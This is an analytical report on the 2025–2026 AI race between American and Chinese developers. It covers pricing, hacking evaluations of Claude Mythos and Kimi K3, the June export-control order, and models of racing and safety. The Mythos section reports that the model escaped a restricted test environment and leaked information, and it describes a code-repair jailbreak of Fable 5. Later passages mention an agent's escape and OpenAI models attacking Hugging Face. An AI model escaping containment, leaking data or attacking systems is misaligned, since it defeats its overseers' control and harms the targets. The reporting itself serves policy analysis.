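In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. One American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 at similar performance. By May 2026 the result had largely reversed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

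Cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model is chosen. CAISI excluded models that performed much worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That is a reasonable choice for a customer looking for the cheapest adequate model. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, the closed model closest to it on short hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Readers could conclude that DeepSeek was a little cheaper than its American rivals if they saw only CAISI's comparison, or about 45 times cheaper if they saw only UK AISI's.

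Both agencies counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. Both also used the developers' advertised prices, which may be above or below what it costs to run the models. Cost also affects the capability gap, because CAISI gives each model an equal number of tokens, not an equal budget. By UK AISI's figures, one long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro many more times, which would close part of the gap on tasks where success depends partly on luck.

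### What public tests miss

Public estimates measure the gap from the date a company releases a model, but the company may have had it for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A rival that matched o3 in July 2025 would have been three months behind by the release date and seven months behind by the announcement. NIST disclosed in 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of models not yet released. The government therefore knows more about the American lead than its public charts show. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and American testers don't have similar access to them.

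Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out five months later and scored almost as high. The difference may reflect efficient engineering at Moonshot, but it also means that OpenAI could run many more experiments as large as Kimi K2.5's training run. Computing capacity matters most where AI does large amounts of work, such as research on the next generation of models.

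Use can differ greatly between models with similar scores. Kimi K2 Thinking was a better model than R1, but a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Use may also affect future capability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. It also predicts that the long-term outcome will depend more on revenue than on ability.

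Tests cannot show how a developer achieved its results, either. In distillation, a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers and can catch up without repeating all of the original research. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. A distilled model might do well on familiar tasks and worse on new ones, which would fit V4 Pro's uneven scores. But training aimed at public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so scores alone cannot show whether a model was distilled.

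Distillation matters for forecasts because it depends on access to the leader's models. If American companies managed to block it, Chinese developers that relied on it should fall further behind over the following months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap because of this, export controls and the state of China's own chips. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which of these was responsible.

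## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better at hacking than any before it. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched the best American models on some tests and was far behind on others. Outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, so the main dispute is whether each response was proportionate to the danger. With Kimi K3, people also disagreed about how good the model was, and many took a position before any government had published an evaluation.

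### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7 and decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's internal tests had shown that the model could find hidden software flaws faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human team, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library, and that it escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a small group of vetted companies use the model for defence.

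UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* largely supports the developer's claims. The institute gave the model capture-the-flag tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds later results from the same simulation.

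| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models tested by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms had no consequences for the model, and the testers gave the model access to the network at the start. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but that its ability to break into well-defended ones was uncertain. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

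That second limit lasted about a month. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts in UK AISI's tests, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The institute had already shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking ability took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That change raised the implied yearly growth from about threefold to nearly sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

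### How banks and governments responded

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and said the bankers were in town that day anyway.

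The urgent summons from the country's two most senior financial officials was a proportionate response, even if it sounds like panic. The meeting took up part of an afternoon for a few executives, while a successful attack on a large bank could cost billions of dollars. It would have been worth holding even if Anthropic had probably been exaggerating. Its weakness was that it was small and private. Five banks attended, according to Notice & Comment, and smaller banks, which may have weaker defences, had to rely on the news.

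UK AISI advised all organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. These steps help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so they would have been worth taking even if Mythos Preview had been less capable than expected.

### China's reaction to Mythos

Some early reactions in China were sceptical. ChinaTalk took its subtitle from a comment that seemed to compare Anthropic's restricted release to a protection racket. By June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, was describing a "startling breakthrough". In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), he warned that it could concentrate power in a few technology companies and intensify competition between countries.

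The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that Chinese officials believed models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. They drew up possible countermeasures but had no immediate plans to use them, partly because President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September. This was a restrained response to a model China could not test. Chinese officials could still read UK AISI's results, which were better evidence than American officials had about Soviet missiles in 1958.

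### The US order of June 12

In June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards. That month President Trump also signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

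At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

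The government cited national security but gave no details, so the public account of its reasons comes mostly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

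The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Fable's safeguards had failed completely, anyone could have used a hacking tool that Anthropic itself wanted to restrict. A short suspension is also easier to reverse than a cyberattack, and officials who heard of one successful jailbreak could not know on the first day how much further it would go.

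Even so, the order was poorly suited to that danger. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order restricted people by nationality. This may be because it relied on export-control law, which was designed to keep technology from foreigners and which the Commerce Department could use quickly. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported problem was in Fable's safeguards. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found only flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find, blocking it while leaving GPT-5.5 available would prevent very little harm.

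#### What changed by June 30

On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes a letter to Anthropic in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

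Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocked the technique. A source at the company told Reuters that software makers had already fixed the flaws it had revealed. No public evidence shows that officials found a more serious jailbreak in those 18 days or decided the first one was harmless. The problem therefore seems to have had a narrow solution that Anthropic could have started on without shutting down two models, if officials had told it what worried them.

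On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction to a real danger. It would look more reasonable if the government had secret evidence of a broader jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but officials could have checked in a day or two whether other models could find the same flaws, which was its main claim. Anthropic also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, so it was not objecting to regulation in general.

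The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Critics complained that officials were deciding which companies to trust without explaining how. But the episode shows that the government was willing to hold back America's two leading developers because of hacking risks, despite its fear of losing the AI race. On June 30, 16 days before Kimi K3 came out, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, asked how the government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

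### Kimi K3's first week

#### July 16–17: rankings and lessons

Within hours of its release on July 16, Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for web-page code with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. On Arena's scale, that 48-point lead means users preferred Kimi's answer about 57% of the time. Zhang (2026) reported in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Kimi K3 came first in six of the seven categories. Moonshot itself said the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

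By the next afternoon, well-known commentators had drawn very different lessons. In *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Sacks, the adviser in the headline, warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. The AI researcher Gary Marcus questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were spending on AI and called for a congressional investigation.

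Sacks had drawn a similar conclusion from DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, when he said it justified repealing President Biden's AI order. The June order was the clearest recent case of the government holding American models back. It took two models off the market for 18 days but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones, so it should have had little effect on the capability gap. It could have driven customers away from American companies, which is a reasonable but separate complaint. Sacks's argument would be stronger if it named a rule that slowed research and estimated the delay in months.

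#### July 17–20: share prices and the $314 billion

Shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft fell on Friday, July 17, because investors feared that customers would switch to open-weight models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research company Morningstar, called the selling "misplaced" because he did not believe that American businesses would adopt Chinese models to save money. This reason was weak, since some were already doing so. A better reason is that all three companies rent out computers on which customers can run open-weight models, so they would recover some of the lost business.

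The largest figure in the news that week was $314 billion. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said that this much had disappeared from IG's estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth. Neither company had listed shares, so this was a change in one firm's estimates, whereas Nvidia's $589 billion loss in January 2025 was based on its share price. The estimate still mattered because both companies had filed confidentially to go public, and a lower valuation would leave them with less money for computers and staff.

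Shares in the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, lost almost 40% in two trading days, one of the steepest falls. Investors had regarded Zhipu as China's best developer of open-weight models until Kimi K3 appeared. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday, July 20, as investors expected competition to increase demand for chips. A belief that AI models were becoming cheaper and easier to replace, which is bad for any company that sells them, explains these movements better than a simple bet that China had beaten America.

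#### July 20–21: talk of a ban

On July 20, Axios reported that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and other pressure on companies, rather than a ban. Officials had discussed such measures well before Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department had also drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models, but other officials blocked them because they feared the rules would harm innovation.

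The release of Kimi K3 therefore revived an old plan. It also helped that some opponents of the restrictions had left the administration. A source told Axios that what was really happening was "slower and more durable" than a ban. Chinese analysts quoted by Zhang said restrictions would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that relied on the models. Both points are plausible, although the newspaper that published them had an interest in making them.

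Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, described fears in Silicon Valley on July 21 that the gap had shrunk to weeks. Nobody had yet published a government test of the model.

#### July 22: chips and distillation

In a post on X, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", and of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The United States bars the sale of those chips to Chinese companies. *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) contrasts these accusations with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia would benefit from that policy, and Huang's reply did not address whether Moonshot had used the chips.

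*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, Chang and Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3. Kratsios may have had intelligence that he could not publish, but his word "likely" shows that he was inferring how Moonshot had used the chips. If he was right, Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how well China can do without American chips. The problem would be a failure of enforcement, and the remedy would be to close the loophole.

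The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Anthropic released it in June, shut it down on June 12 and began restoring access on July 1, so the public could use it for less than four weeks before Kimi K3 came out. That was enough time for Moonshot to collect answers for a final round of tuning, but such tuning would hardly explain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could also have collected answers from older Claude models over a much longer period.

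The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation would explain why the model was good at general tasks but much weaker at hacking. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a company that put less effort into training its model to hack would get the same result.

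### The joint assessment of July 23

UK AISI and CAISI used two main tests, ExploitBench and the 32-step network simulation. ExploitBench, written at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a flaw and tries to build a working attack from it, with credit for each stage it reaches.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
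|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Full code execution, the most serious result, lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, which does not prove that it never could. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the model's true success rate would probably be under about 7%, far below the American average of 49%.

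In the network test, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6. The first American model to do better was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before Kimi K3's release. By this rough estimate, Kimi K3 was a little over three months behind, or about five if its one-step lead over Opus 4.6 was luck. Either figure contradicts the claim that the gap had shrunk to weeks, at least for hacking.

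The single complete attack is harder to interpret, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

#### Caveats

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model before July 27 limited them to a few tests, so they calculated Kimi K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone. They scored other models on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. They also repeated UK AISI's warning that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a route deliberately built for the attacker.

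The testers compared Kimi K3 with American models whose outer safeguards they had switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For such a criminal, the difference between Kimi K3 and an American model could therefore be much smaller than 32% against 76%, and Kimi K3 might even be more useful.

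The assessment also covered only hacking. It did not examine how well Kimi K3 did mathematics, whether it wrote better web pages than Fable 5, or whether its developer had used banned chips.

### How officials described the gap

The two agencies summarised their findings carefully. They wrote that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best models on preliminary cyber evaluations, and mentioned its lead over GLM-5.2 and its weak safeguards in the same summary. They were less careful in the caption of one chart, which described a comparison of "aggregate capabilities" although the chart covered only hacking and the point for Kimi K3 came from one benchmark. Someone who saw only the chart could easily conclude that the model was far behind in everything.

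Members of Congress made the opposite mistake in November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cybersecurity. Its evidence was an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

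The committees' evidence supports a different and more important claim, that by September anyone could download a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. The committees say that removing the downloadable model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. This would be just as worrying if the leading American labs were two years ahead.

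### The case that alarm was justified

The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models was shrinking when measured in months. UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in July 2026, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. But the difference in ability may not have shrunk. If ability doubled every eight months in 2025, an eight-month gap made the leading models twice as capable. If it doubled every 4.7 months in 2026, a gap of five and a half months made them about 2.3 times as capable. Both gaps are midpoints of rough ranges, so the difference between 2 and 2.3 means little. The leaders were probably not losing their advantage over Chinese developers as fast as the gap in months was shrinking.

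Even so, open-weight models were quickly getting better at hacking. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 about a month later. An attacker can also try more than once. If Kimi K3 completes such an attack 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Real companies have alarms that might end the campaign after the first attempt, but a criminal can attack 22 different companies instead.

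Several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea suffered breaches within days of each other in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are correct, a model can help attackers cause harm even when it trails the leading American models, as DeepSeek's did by every published estimate.

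Moonshot published the weights on July 27, but running Kimi K3 privately takes expensive equipment. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Many small-time criminals therefore couldn't run the model privately, though organised groups and governments could.

All of this supports stronger defences, faster software updates and quick testing of new models. It is a much weaker argument for banning American companies from using Kimi K3, because a hacker would ignore the ban. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face that July, the company's defenders used open-weight models to help stop them. A broad ban could have denied them some of those models.

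### What became of the ban proposals

By early December 2026, the US government had tightened access to chips and Congress was considering limits on who could use Chinese models, but there was no general ban on the models.

| Proposal or measure | Whom it would affect | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more Chinese model developers to the Entity List over distillation | The developers and their American suppliers | No action by mid-October |
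| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced in the House on October 1 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Proposed |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |
| Duty to disclose use of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion in November |

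Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the FIREWALL Act would also cover products built on Chinese models, so an American company that built an office program on Kimi K3 could not sell it to the government. The bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, unlike Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025, which had none for safety research. Companies that sell to both public and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of their products.

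Entity List restrictions would not have removed the models from circulation. Zhipu was already on the list, and people could still download its newest model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, such as chips.

In July, Bessent had suggested sanctions against developers that stole intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply, according to The Next Web. American companies then took some steps to prevent such theft themselves. In October, Anthropic said that new technical barriers had cut by 90–99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to act, as Zhou reports.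 His preference for less regulation thus extended to Chinese models, so it is harder to dismiss as a wish to help American developers.

#### Exempting American open-weight models

On August 4, the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing new models before release. The plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempted American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the exemption. Officials could still ask to test an open-weight model later if its abilities improved sharply.

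The White House may have exempted open-weight models to help American companies compete with models like Kimi K3, but no public evidence shows this. The exemption made some sense because the best American open-weight models were weaker than the closed ones. However, it covers the models for which testing before release is most valuable. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, whereas it can correct or withdraw a closed one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

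In September, Congress also advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees made 12 recommendations in November, including support for American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration was meanwhile considering whether to make such companies disclose their use.

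#### The November chip rule

The most consequential measure was a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip ban by renting computers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

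The rule closely fits Kratsios's July allegation that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. But the rule had causes besides Kimi K3. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) connects the rule with the scrutiny of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Unlike a ban on using Kimi K3, the rule would make sense even if the model was months behind, because it deals with how Chinese developers might build the next one.

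The rule's effects could be large. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in late November that the rule and the new barriers to distillation were both constraining Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) expected Zhipu's next model to slip from November into 2027, and the time between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Four months after headlines announced the end of America's lead, coverage had shifted to how far Chinese developers might fall behind. That forecast needs the same caution as the July headlines, because the rule had been in force for less than two weeks.

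## Whether falling behind makes developers less careful: models and experiments, 2013–2026

A company's record cannot show how careful the company would have been if its rival had released nothing. Researchers have tried to find out by building mathematical models of what self-interested developers would do and by running games in which people or language models play the developers. The mathematical models differ on whether developers take more care when they can see a rival's progress. In the main experiment, players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, but the evidence that falling behind made them less careful is weaker.

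### A race decided by one choice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. The model uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by cutting safety.
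- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster.

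If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, neither has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. That lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by half a point, which cancels the gain.

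If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Weaker teams cut safety more because they are less likely to win otherwise. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team has to protect its lead. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. If the stronger team chose a safety level above 0.4, the weaker one could overtake it by taking no precautions, and would lose nothing by trying. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the stronger one could choose complete safety without being overtaken. The average risk over all possible pairs is 42%.

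The table applies the model's formulas to this case and four others.

| Teams (n) | Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

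Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but the last row shows that more information does not always mean more danger. When capability matters little and teams hardly mind losing, a team that sees only its own low capability cuts safety sharply. If it could see that it had a small lead, it could be careful.

#### False beliefs in the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information teams have is correct, but one can use their formula to estimate the effect of a false belief. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, and the stronger team wrongly believes its rival's is 1.1. It cuts its safety from 1 to 0.4 and still wins easily. The mistake raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60%.

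Underestimating a rival is dangerous too. If the rival's capability is really 1.1 but the stronger team believes it is 0.3, the stronger team chooses complete safety. The rival can then win with any safety level below 0.6, so the risk of disaster is more than 40% and the more careful team loses the race.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar argument without the mathematics. It warns that a project's leaders could take catastrophic risks if they wrongly believed they were in an arms race or misjudged how close the race was. It recommends spending heavily on intelligence about China's real progress. Better intelligence would prevent mistakes like the one in the example, but if a rival really is close, it would give the leaders a reason to cut safety.

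### Slowing down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about information in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote their model in September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, and asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help.

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to racing. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

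Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20%, a year of racing by its rival lowers them by about 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Each firm then gains about 10% a year if both race and about 5% if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing together therefore gains each firm an extra 5% a year, which is worthwhile only if the added risk of disaster is lower than that.

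If its rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows to the pace of safety research gives up half of the 20% a year it would gain from its own progress. It will slow down on its own only if the risk is higher than 10% a year.

| Added risk of disaster from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and no lasting joint slowdown holds |
| 5–10% a year | They may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
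| Above 10% a year | A joint slowdown can hold, and racing regardless no longer pays |

In general, the two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and g is the speed of safety research. Between these thresholds, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced, but that is enough to make it race.

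Falling behind makes a firm hurry in this model too. Even when the two firms slow down together, the one behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if safety research is not too far behind. The follower's haste adds no danger in the model, which assumes that risk depends only on the more advanced firm. That assumption would be wrong for a follower that releases a dangerous AI system with weak safeguards.

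#### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the slowdown can use the delay to build a lead in secret. If the firms discount later profits at 15% a year and the other figures are as above, the paper's formula implies that a slowdown can survive a delay of up to about one year when racing carries a 5.5% risk of disaster a year. At 7%, it can survive a delay of up to nearly five years, because cheating is less attractive when it is more dangerous. Above 10%, it can survive any delay. In all of these cases, both firms may still end up racing if each expects the other to race.

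This version of the model assumes that a firm's capabilities create risk only after release. That assumption looks doubtful now that the agent's escape has led OpenAI to pause training. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a firm that cheats endangers itself sooner, but it also endangers a rival that does not know anything has changed.

### Why the models disagree

| Assumption | 2013 model | 2026 model |
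|---|---|---|
| When developers choose | Once | Continuously |
| What they learn about a rival | How capable it is | Whether it has kept to the slower pace |
| What the leader gains | The whole race | Higher profits, while the follower also earns |
| Where safety comes from | Each team's own choice | Research that advances at a fixed rate |
| Usual effect of more information | More danger | An easier slowdown |

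The timing of choices matters most. In the 2013 model a team cannot respond to what its rival does, so it can use knowledge of the rival's capability only to judge how careful it can be without losing the race. In the 2026 model each firm can speed up if the other cheats, and this threat discourages cheating, but only if cheating is visible fairly soon.

The threat also makes false alarms harmful. In one strategy that sustains the slowdown, a firm starts racing permanently as soon as it sees that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that such signals may be late but are never wrong. If a firm followed this rule when headlines were exaggerated, a false report of a rival's progress could end the slowdown just as a true one would.

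*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, also examines how information can change how much developers spend on safety. It studies rivals that differ in capability and have incomplete information about it, which is closer to real developers' situation than complete knowledge or complete ignorance.

#### Sharing research

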